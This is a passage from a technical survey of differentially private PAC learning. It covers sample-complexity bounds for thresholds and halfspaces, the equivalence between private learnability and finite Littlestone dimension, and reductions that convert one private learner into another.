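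With probability at least 1 − β, these thresholds mislabel at most a share α of all the examples. At most a share β of the coordinates can then have an error rate above α/β. The coordinate with the real data is random and looks like all the others, so its error rate is that high with probability at most β. Its threshold would usually solve the original hard problem. Since that requires n of order log* T, proper learning of the class requires order k·log* T/α examples.

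For a single threshold, this result makes little difference in practice, because log* T is at most 5 for every T up to 2^65,536 and the log(1/δ) factor in the known learners is larger. But k·log* T can be much larger than log(1/δ).

The construction relies on a point that every concept labels 1. Point functions have no such point, and a combination of k point functions is a point function on lists, which a private learner can learn from a number of examples independent of T and k.

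The slicing method gives a nearly matching upper bound. To learn a rectangle in k dimensions, the learner goes through the coordinates one by one. In each one, it cuts off a slice of the positive examples with the smallest values and another with the largest, and uses a private interior point of each slice as one end of the rectangle. Cohen and colleagues proved that this takes about k·log* T examples. The 2013 algorithm of Beimel and colleagues needed about k³·8^(log* T).

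### Halfspaces: one coordinate at a time

A halfspace labels a point in d dimensions according to which side of a plane it lies on. In one dimension, a halfspace is a threshold or its mirror image. Suppose each coordinate takes one of L values. Without privacy, order d examples are enough for constant α and β, and under pure privacy the number needed is of order d²·log L.

In 2019, Amos Beimel, Shay Moran and colleagues generalised the median to higher dimensions. A center point of n points in d dimensions is a point such that every halfspace containing it also contains at least n/(d + 1) of the n points. A center point always exists. The Tukey depth of a point x is the smallest number of data points in any halfspace that contains x.

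A center point can combine many halfspaces into one. A halfspace is given by a list of coefficients, so it is a point in a parameter space. The parameters that mislabel a given example form a halfspace in that space. If a center point of several learned halfspaces mislabels an example, then at least a fraction of order 1/d of those halfspaces mislabel it too. The center point's error is therefore at most of order d times their average error.

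The 2019 algorithm finds a deep point privately by fixing one coordinate at a time. It scores each value of the first coordinate by the greatest depth that any choice of the other coordinates can reach. The points of at least a given depth form a convex set, so this score is quasi-concave and RecConcave can optimise it. The algorithm then fixes the first coordinate and moves on to the second.

A 2020 paper by Haim Kaplan and colleagues treated learning a halfspace directly as a linear feasibility problem. Each labelled example is a linear inequality on the halfspace's coefficients, and the learner looks for coefficients that satisfy almost all of the inequalities. The natural score is the number of satisfied inequalities, but it may no longer be quasi-concave after an imperfect choice of an earlier coefficient. Karni and Tsfadia repeat an example from the paper. The inequalities z2 ≥ z1 and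 z2 ≤ −z1 have common solutions when z1 is at most 0. If the algorithm has already fixed z1 = 1, then z2 = 1 and z2 = −1 each satisfy one inequality, but z2 = 0, between them, satisfies neither.

To repair this, Kaplan and colleagues gave a point a score of at least q whenever it lies in the convex hull of points that each satisfy q inequalities. Any point in such a hull is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of those points, and it can violate an inequality only if at least one of them does. So if each of them violates a share η of the inequalities, their average violates at most a share (d + 1)η.

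With the improved optimiser of Cohen and colleagues, both constructions need about d^2.5 · 2^(log* L) examples. The error per coordinate has to be about α/d², because errors add up over d coordinates and converting to actual depth or satisfied inequalities multiplies them by about d again. The remaining factor of √d comes from composing d private steps.

The lower bound for quasi-concave optimisation seemed to rule out a smaller dependence on L with this method. Nissim, Tsfadia and Yan (2025), in *Differentially Private Quasi-Concave Optimization*, found a way around it. The lower bound covers arbitrary quasi-concave scores, whereas the scores for center points and halfspaces hardly change, as a share of the data, if we compute them from a random part of the data. Their algorithm, IPConcave, chooses a coordinate as follows:

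1. Divide the data at random into blocks.
2. In each block, compute the best value of the coordinate, without any privacy protection.
3. Run the interior-point algorithm of Cohen and colleagues on these values.

Each block's best value is also good for the full dataset. The score is quasi-concave, so the output, which lies between two such values, is good too. One record affects only one block and therefore only one value. About log* L blocks are enough for constant ε.

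Each block needs about d/ρ² records to approximate all scores to within ρ. Since ρ has to be about α/d², that is about d⁵/α² records per block. Composition multiplies this by √d, so the total is about d^5.5·log* L for constant α. Huang and colleagues claimed a bound of about d·log* L, but Nissim and colleagues showed that the algorithm is not differentially private.

Any class of VC dimension 1 can be represented by halfspaces in three dimensions. The new bound therefore gives a private learner that uses about log* |X| examples for every such class on a finite domain X.

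The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors and treat α, β, ε and δ as constants. The last column gives each bound's value for ten features of 16 bits.

| Bound for halfspaces | Order of the number of examples | d = 10, L = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure privacy, upper and lower bound | d² · log L | 1,600 |
| Center points (2019) and linear feasibility (2020) | d^2.5 · 2^(log* L) | 5,060 |
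| Nissim and colleagues (2025) | d^5.5 · log* L | 1.3 million |
| Lower bound for proper learners | d · log* L | 40 |
| Lower bound for all learners | d + log* L | 14 |

In ten dimensions, the 2025 bound is smaller than the earlier one only if log* L is at least 14, and even in two dimensions L would have to exceed 2^65,536. In 2026, Karni and Tsfadia reduced the factor d^5.5 to d^2.5 and kept the factor log* L. Their bound is still about d^1.5 times the lower bound for proper learners.

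## 2018 to 2020: private learnability equals finite Littlestone dimension

The 2015 lower bound of order log* T covered only proper learners for thresholds. An improper learner might still have needed only a constant number of examples, which would have made thresholds over all the whole numbers privately learnable. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) ruled this out in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*. In 2020, Mark Bun, Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved a converse. Alon, Bun and colleagues (2022) stated the combined theorem in *Private and Online Learnability Are Equivalent*, which is that a concept class is learnable under approximate differential privacy if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

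"Learnable" here means that for every α and β, some finite number n of examples is enough when ε is a small constant such as 0.1 and δ is smaller than every fixed power of 1/n. The impossibility half of the theorem holds even for δ of order 1/(n² log n), so the theorem does not depend on the exact convention for δ.

The Littlestone dimension, written d from here on, is also the best mistake bound in online learning. A class is therefore privately learnable exactly when an online learner can keep its number of mistakes below a finite bound, even when an adversary chooses the examples. This equivalence holds although online learning has no privacy requirement and private learning involves no such adversary.

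### Thresholds inside every class of large Littlestone dimension

A class C contains k thresholds if there are points x_1, …, x_k and concepts h_1, …, h_k in C such that h_i labels x_j with 1 exactly when j ≤ i. On these points the concepts behave like threshold functions. By binary search, a class that contains k thresholds has Littlestone dimension at least ⌊log2 k⌋.

A class of Littlestone dimension d must contain at least log2 d thresholds, rounded down. Saharon Shelah proved this in 1978 in model theory, a branch of logic where the same dimension is called the 2-rank. Hunter Chase and James Freitag noticed in 2018 that the two notions coincide. According to Bhatia and Glasgow (2021) in *ALT Highlights*, Maryanthe Malliaris, a model theorist, and Moran discussed mathematics on their walks to a combinatorics class that Noga Alon taught at Princeton, and soon noticed the connection between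 their fields.

Alon and colleagues include a short combinatorial proof. They take a mistake tree of depth 2m − 1 that the class realises, pick any concept h, and colour each node red if h labels its point 1 and blue if h labels it 0. By induction, the coloured tree always contains a complete subtree of depth m that is all red or all blue.

Suppose there is a red subtree of depth m, with the point x at its root. The proof keeps only the concepts that label x 0. They realise the part of the subtree on the 0 side of x, which has depth m − 1. Since h labels x and all the remaining points 1, while all the remaining concepts label x 0, h can serve as the largest threshold and x as the largest point. In the blue case, h becomes the smallest threshold and the root the smallest point. The same step is then repeated in the smaller tree. Each round gives one threshold and roughly halves the depth,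 so a tree of depth d gives about log2 d thresholds.

A private learner for C also learns the thresholds inside C, so a lower bound for thresholds on T points is enough, provided it holds for improper learners.

### Ramsey's theorem makes any learner predictable

Lower-bound proofs usually fix one distribution that is hard for every learner. Liu and Tang (2026) explain in their course notes, *Private and Online Learnability are Equivalent*, that no such distribution exists for private learners of thresholds, because a learner that knows the distribution can choose from a short list of candidates. The hard examples must therefore depend on the learner, which may be any rule that turns samples into functions.

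Ramsey theory, a part of combinatorics, studies regular pieces inside large arbitrary structures. In any group of six people, for example, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Alon and colleagues used Ramsey theory to find a part of the domain on which a given learner treats all points alike.

Suppose a learner receives an even number n of examples x_1 < … < x_n, with the first half labelled 1 and the second half labelled 0. For any other point x, the learner's output assigns label 1 to x with some probability. A subset of the domain is homogeneous for the learner if, whenever the examples and x come from the subset, this probability depends only on how many examples lie below x, up to an error of 1/(100n). The learner's behaviour on these samples is then approximately described by n + 1 numbers p_0, p_1, …, p_n, where p_i is the probability when i examples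 lie below x. If a learner treats even and odd ages differently, the set of all ages is not homogeneous for it, but the set of even ages may be.

The proof finds such a subset by assigning a colour to every set of n + 1 points in the domain. For each point in the set, the learner is given the balanced sample on the other n points, and the probability that its output labels the omitted point 1 is rounded to a multiple of 1/(100n). The set's colour is the list of these n + 1 rounded probabilities, so there are (100n + 1)^(n+1) possible colours.

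Ramsey's theorem guarantees that a large enough domain has a large subset in which all sets of n + 1 points have the same colour. Such a subset is homogeneous for the learner. A quantitative version that Paul Erdős and Richard Rado proved in 1952 gives a subset of size at least

log^(n)(T) / 2^(c·n·log n),

where log^(n) means n logarithms in a row and c is a constant. The argument does not use privacy, and it works for every learner, however strange.

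### Why privacy limits the size of a homogeneous set

The rest of the proof is short for a proper learner, whose output is a threshold. This threshold must usually fall between the smallest and the largest example of a balanced sample. On a homogeneous set, there is therefore some position k such that, for every sample, the output falls between the k-th and the (k+1)-th example with probability at least of order 1/n. We can place these two examples at the ends of any one of many disjoint intervals and leave the others fixed. The resulting samples differ in at most two records, so by privacy the output on any one of them must fall into each interval with probability at least of order 1/n. Since the intervals are disjoint, there can be at most about n of them, but a large homogeneous set contains many more.

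An improper learner may output a function that switches between 0 and 1 in many places, so a single output may not identify an interval. Alon and colleagues instead extracted a position from many outputs.

If n is increased by a factor of 9, one can assume that the learner labels most of its own sample correctly. With α = β = 1/16, the probability that it labels an example correctly, averaged over the sample, is at least 7/8. Some example in the first half must then receive the label 1 with probability at least 3/4, and some example in the second half with probability at most 1/4. If either example is moved one place to the side, privacy ensures that the learner gives the vacated point the label 1 with almost the same probability as before. So some p_i is close to 2/3 or above, and a later one is close to 1/3 or below. These are at most n steps apart, so the probability must drop by at least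 1/(4n) in some step.

Suppose the probability of label 1 drops at the i-th example, and the other examples are arranged so that almost the whole homogeneous set lies between that example's two neighbours. Wherever we put the i-th example in this gap, points in the gap below it receive the label 1 with probability at least r + 1/(10n), and points in the gap above it with probability at most r − 1/(10n), for some fixed r. The drop therefore moves with a single record, and the output depends slightly on that record's position.

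One output is not enough to detect this small difference, but the average of R independent outputs on the same sample is, once R is large enough. A binary search can then find the record among 2^s positions in s steps. The search checks only s points, so R of order n²·log s is enough to make all s checks correct with probability at least 2/3.

By composition, R runs of a (0.1, δ)-private learner are (0.1R, δR)-private, so the search has similar output distributions on two samples that differ only in the position of the i-th example. On any fixed sample, the search must return each of the 2^s positions with probability at least e^(−0.1R)/2. It returns only one position, so these probabilities sum to at most 1. Therefore 2^s · e^(−0.1R)/2 ≤ 1, and s is at most of order R.

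Since R grows only with log s, the inequality limits s, and therefore the size of the homogeneous set. Alon and colleagues obtain the limit 2^(c·n²·log² n), for another constant c. If the search had to check all 2^s points, R would be of order n²·s, so the inequality would hold for every s.

This is a packing argument like the one for pure privacy in 2010, but it works for a realistic δ. In the earlier argument the samples differed in up to all n records, so group privacy multiplied δ by a factor exponential in n. Here the samples differ in one record and composition multiplies δ only by R, so a δ of order 1/(n² log n) is small enough.

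### Why the bound is log* and no more

Ramsey's theorem gives a homogeneous set of at least log^(n)(T)/2^(c·n·log n) points, and privacy limits such a set to 2^(c·n²·log² n) points. Applying the logarithm n times to T therefore gives at most an exponential of a polynomial in n. About log* n more logarithms bring this below 1, so log* T ≤ n + log* n + a constant, and n must be at least of order log* T.

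The privacy half of the proof gives a much stronger bound than this. A learner that was homogeneous on the whole domain would need about √(log T) examples, up to a factor of log log T. The bound weakens when the proof applies Ramsey's theorem, because each additional example adds one point to the sets being coloured, and each additional point makes the required domain exponentially larger.

For thresholds, a better proof cannot recover much of this loss. Cohen and colleagues' 2022 learner needs only slightly more than log* T examples, so it has no homogeneous set larger than about 2^((log* T)²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

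A class of Littlestone dimension d contains about log2 d thresholds, and log*(log2 d) is log* d − 1. Every private learner for the class, proper or improper, therefore needs at least order log* d examples. If d is infinite, the class contains arbitrarily many thresholds, and no number of examples is enough to learn it privately. Thresholds over the whole numbers are such a class, although a few dozen examples are enough to learn them without privacy.

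### Global stability

In 2018 Alon and colleagues left open whether every class of finite Littlestone dimension has a private learner. The exponential mechanism does not settle this, because an infinite class has no finite list of candidates fixed in advance. Bun, Livni and Moran obtained a finite list from a property they called global stability.

A learner is globally stable with parameter η if, for every target and distribution, there is a single hypothesis that it outputs with probability at least η. Differential privacy compares the learner's outputs on two datasets that differ in one record, whereas global stability concerns its outputs on two independent samples.

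Point functions have a simple globally stable learner. It outputs the point function at j if its sample contains an example (j, 1), and otherwise the function that is 0 everywhere. For a given target there are only two possible outputs, so one of them has probability at least 1/2. A threshold learner that outputs the threshold at its largest example with label 1 is not globally stable, because on a distribution spread over many points it almost never outputs the same threshold twice.

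### A tournament between runs of the online learner

The general construction starts from the online learner that makes at most d mistakes. After the learner has processed some labelled examples, its current hypothesis is the function that maps each possible next point to the label it would predict. This hypothesis agrees with all the examples processed so far.

Suppose we run the online learner on two independent random samples. If both runs often end with the same hypothesis, the learner is already globally stable, because the probability of such a match is at most the probability of the most likely hypothesis. If they rarely match, there is usually a point on which the two hypotheses disagree, and one of them must be wrong there. The construction uses this point to force a mistake. In slightly simplified form, one match works as follows:

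1. Run the online learner twice, each time on its own block of b real examples.
2. If both runs end with the same hypothesis, give up. Otherwise, choose a point x on which the hypotheses differ, and guess the label of x with a fair coin.
3. Keep the run whose hypothesis contradicts the guess, and add x with the guessed label to its examples.

If the guess is right, the surviving run has made a mistake on a sequence that the target fits. In the next round, two independent surviving runs each process b fresh real examples and are matched under the same rules. After k rounds with correct guesses, the surviving run has made at least k mistakes.

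The process cannot continue beyond d rounds. After d mistakes on correctly labelled examples, the hypothesis must equal the target everywhere, since any wrong prediction would allow mistake d + 1. All runs with correct guesses then end with the target, so either some hypothesis is common after an earlier round or the target is common after round d. The right number of rounds is not known in advance, so the learner picks a number from 0 to d at random, which lowers η by a factor of d + 1.

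The common hypothesis is also accurate. Each run ends by processing a fresh block of b examples, and its output agrees with all of them. A function with error above α agrees with b fresh examples with probability at most e^(−αb). If b is larger than ln(1/η)/α, this probability is less than η, so a function that is output with probability η or more has error at most α.

### From global stability to privacy

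A globally stable learner may not be private, because its output can depend heavily on one record. To make a private learner from it, Bun, Livni and Moran used disjoint samples:

1. Run the globally stable learner on N disjoint samples, which gives N hypotheses.
2. Publish the hypotheses that occur often, using a stable histogram, which releases only values whose noisy count passes a threshold.
3. With fresh examples and the exponential mechanism, choose a hypothesis from the published list.

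One person's record affects at most one of the N runs, and so at most one hypothesis in the histogram. The most common hypothesis occurs about ηN times. To pass the threshold, it must occur on the order of log(1/δ)/ε times, so N must be of order log(1/δ)/(ηε), ignoring smaller logarithmic terms. The published list contains at most about 2/η hypotheses, so the last step takes only order log(1/η)/(αε) examples, plus the usual term for β.

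### Where the double exponential comes from

The number of runs depends on 1/η, and η depends on the probability that all the guesses in a tournament are right. To be safe, the proof requires correct guesses in both runs, because the coin also decides which of the two survives, and a run with false labels in its history may be more likely to survive. The proof therefore can't use the probability 2^(−k), which comes from counting only the k guesses in the history of a run that survives k rounds.

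If p_k is the probability that all guesses are right after k rounds, then p_(k+1) is about p_k²/2, since both histories and the new guess must be right. Starting from p_0 = 1, this gives 1/2, 1/8 and 1/128 for the first three rounds, and in general

p_d = 2^(−(2^d − 1)).

The tournament tree has 2^d − 1 matches, each with its own coin, so the probability shrinks doubly exponentially in d. For d = 5, it is about one in two billion.

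One run of the tournament needs only on the order of 4^d/α examples, because it uses fewer than 2^(d+1) blocks, each of length on the order of 2^d/α. The double exponential comes from N, the number of runs needed for the common hypothesis to appear often enough for the histogram.

The first version of the proof gave a single exponential, 2^(O(d)). Two surveys that predate the correction, Bhatia and Glasgow's post and Joseph's *Differentially Private PAC Learning* (2020), repeat this figure. Liu and Tang give the corrected, doubly exponential form.

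The construction is not useful for small finite classes. Thresholds on 31 points have 32 concepts and Littlestone dimension 5, so the private learner would need billions of runs, while the 2008 learner needs 293 examples with α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.5. The result matters for infinite classes, for which the 2008 learner gives no bound.

### Which classes, and how many examples

The theorem determines which classes are privately learnable, as these examples show.

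| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Learnable without privacy | Learnable under approximate privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the whole numbers | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Lines in the real plane | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1 | infinite | yes | no |
| Halfspaces in the real plane | 3 | infinite | yes | no |
| All functions on the whole numbers | infinite | infinite | no | no |

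Model theorists have studied classes of finite Littlestone dimension for decades under the name of stability. Their results give many more examples, such as the solution sets of polynomial equations of bounded degree over the complex numbers.

Global stability is a third way to characterize the same classes. *The unstable formula theorem revisited via algorithms* (2022) states that a class has finite Littlestone dimension exactly when there is a fixed η > 0 such that, for every α and β, the class has a globally stable learner with parameter η. In the tournament, too, η depends only on d, and a smaller α only lengthens the blocks.

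Less is known about partial concept classes, whose concepts may leave some points without a label. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) proves that private learning still requires finite Littlestone dimension, including when there are more than two labels. However, a partial class can contain only a bounded number of thresholds and still not be privately learnable. Shelah's link between trees and thresholds fails for partial classes. His proof colours every node by the label that one concept gives it, which is impossible if that concept has no label there. In 2024 it was still unknown whether every partial class of finite Littlestone dimension has a private learner.

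For ordinary classes, the theorem left a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds on the number of examples. With constant α, β and ε, the lower bound was of order log* d and the upper bound was doubly exponential in d. For d = 5, log* d is 3 and 2^(2^d) is about four billion.

As Joseph noted, no formula in d alone can close this gap. Thresholds on 2^d points have Littlestone dimension d and, with the learners known today, need only slightly more than log* d examples, so no general lower bound can be much higher. The class of all labellings of d points has both Littlestone and VC dimension d, so even a non-private learner needs on the order of d examples, and a general upper bound in d must be at least linear. Liu and Tang report that later constructions lowered the double-exponential upper bound to about d^6 and then to about d^5. Moran and Yan reached a nearly linear bound in 2026.

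## 2010 to 2026: converting one private learner into another

Most of the bounds so far treat α, β, ε and δ as constants. This loses little, because general reductions turn a private learner with one set of parameters into a learner with another, with a known increase in the number of examples. One can therefore design a learner for convenient values, such as ε = 1 and an error of 1/4, and adjust it afterwards. Other reductions change the task, from clean labels to noisy ones, or from one class to a combination of several.

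### Adjusting the four parameters

Subsampling reduces ε. A learner that needs n examples at ε = 1 reaches ε = 0.1 if it runs on a secret random subset of n examples from a sample of about 16n. In general, reaching a smaller ε multiplies the sample size by a factor of order 1/ε and divides δ by the same factor.

Running a private learner on several separate samples reduces its failure probability β. If each run succeeds with probability 1/2, then 11 runs all fail with probability 1/2,048. The exponential mechanism then uses fresh examples to select one of the 11 hypotheses. Each record affects either one run or the selection, so ε does not grow. In the realizable setting, the selection takes on the order of log(1/β)/(αε) examples and at most doubles the error. The total number of examples grows by a factor of order log(1/β).

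Boosting reduces the error α by combining several weak hypotheses in a vote. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan introduced private boosting in 2010. According to *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Alon, Beimel and colleagues, 2020), it reaches error α with a sample larger by a factor of order 1/α. Because the sample size n grows while δ stays about the same, a δ that was well below 1/n for the original learner may be too large for the boosted one.

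Reducing δ alone is harder. With subsampling, going from 10^(−6) to 10^(−12) would take a million times as many examples. Building a small δ into the learner from the start takes far fewer, since tools such as the stable histogram need only a factor of log(1/δ) more examples. The equivalence theorem gives an indirect way to reduce δ. If a class has a private learner that uses n examples with δ of order 1/(n² log n), then the class has finite Littlestone dimension and therefore has private learners for all smaller δ. But the theorem bounds the Littlestone dimension only by a tower of exponentials whose height is of order n, so the new learner may need vastly more examples.

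### Error on the sample and error on new data

Some conversions give a learner a dataset that is not a random sample from any distribution. They need an empirical learner, which makes few mistakes on any dataset that some concept fits. *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* shows how to turn any private learner into an empirical learner. The new learner draws m records with replacement from the dataset of n records and runs the original learner on them. The original learner works for every distribution, including the uniform distribution over the n records, so its hypothesis has error at most α on the dataset.

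A record can appear several times among the m draws, which weakens its protection. The lemma gives a privacy parameter of 6εm/n, as long as that value is at most 1. For ε = 1 and n = 9m it is about 0.67, so the conversion increases the number of examples needed by only a constant factor.

Li, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, point out that the proof also works when m, the number of examples the learner takes, is larger than n, the number of records available. A learner with ε = 0.01 and m = 10,000 can then run on 6εm = 600 records, with a privacy parameter of 1. Each record appears about 17 times on average, and 17 losses of 0.01 add up to 0.17. The factor 6 allows for records that appear unusually often. Together with subsampling, this shows that a smaller ε multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor of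 order 1/ε, at least if we measure error on the sample.

The opposite direction, from low error on the sample to low error on new data, is easy for proper learners. Once n is of order (d·log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α, where d is the VC dimension, any two concepts in the class that rarely disagree on the sample also rarely disagree on new points. An improper learner may output a function from a much richer class, to which this bound does not apply. In the hearing test, the function that is 1 only at ages 12, 25 and 41 makes no mistakes on the six participants but mislabels a 30-year-old.

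Privacy itself rules out this kind of memorising. If we replace one record by a fresh one, the distribution of the hypothesis hardly changes, so the learner is about as likely to mislabel a record it trained on as one it has never seen. In the version that Alon and colleagues use, a private learner whose hypothesis is wrong on a share s of its n examples has, with high probability, an error on new data of at most

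e^(2ε) · (s + (10/(εn)) · ln(1/(εδn))).

With ε = 1, δ = 10^(−8) and n = 100,000, a hypothesis that is wrong on 1% of the sample is wrong on at most about 8% of new points. The bound is loose by a constant factor, but it holds for hypotheses of any complexity.

### Learning from noisy labels

A realizable learner has no accuracy guarantee when no concept fits the data perfectly. LabelBoost gets around this by relabelling the data with a concept that already fits fairly well. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer used this relabelling to convert proper learners to the agnostic setting, and Alon and colleagues extended the conversion to improper ones. Their version splits the sample into halves D and T. As in a round of LabelBoost, it chooses a concept h that makes few mistakes on D and relabels all the points with h. It then draws |D|/9 records with replacement from the relabelled D, runs the realizable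 learner on them, and outputs the learner's hypothesis f. Because the algorithm never publishes h, the privacy analysis of LabelBoost applies, and the total privacy parameter is at most 4.

The algorithm draws new records because h depends on all the relabelled data, which are therefore no longer a random sample. For example, a learner might fail whenever exactly half of its labels are 1. This rarely happens on random data, so the learner can still be a good one. But a concept chosen after seeing the points might label exactly half of them 1, and the learner would then fail every time.

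The accuracy proof has to compare the error of f with that of the best concept in C. With order (d + log(1/β))/α² examples, the error of every concept in C on D is within α of its true error. Since h is nearly the best on D, it is also nearly the best on new data. f agrees with h on most of D, and if f belongs to C, the VC argument extends this agreement to new points.

If f is improper, the proof has to use privacy instead. The bound above applies only to the outputs of a private algorithm, and h is not one. Alon and colleagues therefore imagine that the algorithm also publishes the new labels of T, and they show that it would still protect the records in D. Anyone could then pick a concept h̄ in C that fits the published labels, although the actual algorithm never computes h̄. Since h and h̄ agree on T and both belong to C, they rarely disagree on new points. The comparison of f with h̄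 uses only private outputs, so their agreement on D carries over to new data.

If the realizable learner needs m examples at ε = 1, the agnostic learner needs on the order of

m + (d + log(1/β))/α².

The second term is the number of examples agnostic learning needs without privacy, so at constant ε the conversion requires essentially no extra examples. The error grows by a constant factor, and the failure probability increases by an amount of order δn.

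### Keeping 1/ε out of the sampling term

Subsampling handles smaller ε, but it multiplies both terms by 1/ε, so the second becomes d/(α²ε). At ε = 0.01, the algorithm uses only 1% of its records, even to compare the concepts in C, a step that needs many examples mainly to reduce sampling error.

Li, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Pure Private Agnostic Learning*, removed the extra factor for pure privacy. Their learner draws a random hypothesis set H, as the learner based on the representation dimension does, and runs the exponential mechanism on it with a new score. For each h in H, the score is the smallest value, over all concepts c in C, of

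(share of examples that c mislabels) + (share of points on which c and h disagree).

This quantity is never less than the share of examples that h itself mislabels. Changing one record shifts it by at most 2/n, so the exponential mechanism still works.

If the score were simply h's own mistakes, the learner would have to estimate the error of every function in H to within α, which takes about RepDim(C)/α² examples. With the new score, it needs such precise estimates only for the concepts in C, and these take about d/α² examples. The disagreement between c and h only has to be close to zero, which takes about RepDim(C)/α examples to confirm. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs

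RepDim(C)/(αε) + d/α²

examples. No purely private learner can do better, because the first term is necessary even for clean labels and the second even without privacy. For thresholds on 2^64 values, the 1/α² term in an earlier bound had a coefficient of order 64, and in the new bound the coefficient is of order 1.

Their other paper, on the realizable-to-agnostic transformation, extends the idea to every private learner, with or without δ. It works as follows:

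1. Choose a random set T of εn examples, and call the remaining examples W.
2. List one concept in C for every labelling that C produces on the points of T.
3. Score each listed concept h by the smallest value, over all f in C, of the disagreement between h and f on T plus the error of f on W. Choose h with the exponential mechanism at ε.
4. Relabel T with h and run a private empirical learner with privacy parameter 1 on it.

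Scoring h by its own errors on W would not be private. Suppose T contains the ages 12 and 90 and a third record, which someone replaces. The thresholds 20 and 80 label the ages 12 and 90 identically, so one may be on the old list and the other may take its place on the new list. But they disagree about everyone in W between 21 and 80, so their errors there could be very different. With the new score, both thresholds can use the same f, so their scores differ by at most about the effect of one record in T and one in W.

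The changed record is in W with probability about 1 − ε. The list of concepts then stays the same, and the exponential mechanism guarantees privacy with parameter ε. The record is in T with probability about ε, and the proof then gives only a constant privacy parameter. Because the second case is rare, the overall parameter is of order ε.

If the original realizable learner needs m examples at the target ε, Li and colleagues obtain an agnostic learner with on the order of

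m + (d·log(1/α) + log(1/β))/(αε) + (d + log(1/β))/α²

examples. The middle term is at most about m, up to logarithmic factors, since every private realizable learner needs at least about d/(αε) examples. The added cost is therefore about d/α², whatever the value of ε. The conversion keeps proper learners proper.

### When privacy costs more than sampling

Take a class with VC dimension 10 and Littlestone dimension 10, such as the linear subspaces of dimension at most 10, and let α = β = 0.05 and δ = 10^(−6). The sampling term is (10 + ln 20)/0.05², or about 5,200. For the privacy term we can use the 2026 bound for the realizable setting by Moran and Yan. With d now the Littlestone dimension, it is of order

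(d·ln(d/(αεδ)) + ln(1/β))/(αε).

| ε | Sampling term, 2025 conversion | Sampling term, 2020 conversion with subsampling | Privacy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 3,900 |
| 0.76 | 5,200 | 6,800 | 5,200 |
| 0.1 | 5,200 | 52,000 | 43,400 |
| 0.01 | 5,200 | 520,000 | 480,400 |

The privacy term exceeds the sampling term when ε is below 0.76. Most of the privacy term comes from the logarithm, which is about 19 here. A learner that matched the lower bound of order 10/(αε) would have a privacy term of 200/ε, which exceeds the sampling term only when ε is below about 0.04.

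A smaller α favours the 2025 conversion, because the sampling term grows with 1/α² and the privacy term only with about 1/α. At α = 0.005 and ε = 0.1, the 2025 conversion needs about 1.0 million examples in total, and the older one needs about 5.7 million.

These figures omit the constants, which are large in the proofs. One explicit generalisation bound that Li and colleagues use would require 10.4 million examples for the sampling term alone at α = 0.05. The crossing point at 0.76 is therefore only a rough guide.

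All this assumes that each person contributes one example. *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* (Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a general transformation for the case where each person contributes m examples and privacy covers all of them. It reduces the privacy term in the number of people needed by a factor of about √m and the sampling term by about m, but it worsens the dependence on ε from 1/ε to 1/ε².

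### Combining several classes

Suppose any of k unknown viruses can cause a disease, and for each virus family we have a private learner that can learn to diagnose a single virus. Can we use these learners to diagnose the disease? In general, let G be a fixed rule that turns k bits into one, such as "or" or a majority vote, and let H_1, …, H_k be concept classes. The combined class G(H_1, …, H_k) contains every function G(h_1(x), …, h_k(x)) with each h_i from H_i.

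Alon and colleagues first answered this through the Littlestone dimension. If every H_i has Littlestone dimension at most d, then, up to logarithmic factors, the combined class has Littlestone dimension at most order 4^k·k²·d for any rule G, and order k²·d when G is "or", "and" or a majority vote. The proof for majority votes constructs an online learner that makes few mistakes. For other rules, the proof writes G as a formula of majority votes and negations, and the length of this formula leads to the exponential factor.

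Combining learnable classes therefore gives a learnable class, but the new class can contain exponentially more thresholds. For every t ≥ 6, there is a class with at most t thresholds whose pairwise "or" combinations contain at least 2^⌊t/5⌋ thresholds. This hardly affects the known lower bound for private learning, which depends on log* of the number of thresholds, because log* increases by only 1 when its argument grows exponentially.

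The route through the Littlestone dimension gives poor sample bounds, so Alon and colleagues also built a direct learner. The labels show only the value of G, so there are no labels for the individual parts. Their learner creates them:

1. Divide the sample into k blocks, one for each part.
2. In block i, consider the labellings of the points that H_i can produce. Score each by the smallest error that G can reach with the parts already chosen, this labelling as part i, and the best possible choice of the later parts.
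3. Choose a labelling with the exponential mechanism, relabel the block with it, and run the private learner for H_i to obtain h_i.

Each record belongs to one block, so privacy losses do not add up. Errors do, so each part may add only about α/k. Estimating errors that precisely takes about k²·v/α² examples per block, where v is the VC dimension of the combined class. At constant ε, the total is of order

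(k³·v + k²·ln(k/β))/α² + (the sum of what the k learners need at error α/k and failure probability β/k).

The bound contains the factor 1/α², which is typical of learning with noisy labels, even though the labels in this problem are clean. After the learner has chosen an approximate h_1, there may be no choice of the other parts that fits all the data, so it has to proceed as if the labels were noisy.

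### Restoring a perfect fit after every part

Karni and Tsfadia avoid this by changing the data after each choice so that some concept fits them perfectly again. Their method covers any class whose concepts consist of k parts, such as the coefficients of a halfspace. It needs a private procedure that chooses the next part, given the earlier ones and a sample that they can still fit. The chosen part must leave some completion with error at most τ on that sample. The learner works with a small active sample of m records:

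1. Split the data into a starting block and two reservoirs. Draw the active sample from the starting block, and relabel it with a well-fitting concept in C.
2. Run the procedure on the active sample to choose the next part.
3. Draw m new points from one of the two reservoirs, alternating between them. With LabelBoost, choose a concept that has the parts chosen so far and makes few mistakes on the active sample. Label the new points with it, and make them the active sample.
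4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all k parts are chosen.

Every run of the procedure therefore receives data that some completion fits exactly, even if the original data were noisy or an earlier step went badly. However, the labels change slightly each round. With τ = α/(40k), the new labelling concept differs from the previous one on at most about an α/(2k) fraction of new points, so the changes over k rounds add up to at most about α/2.

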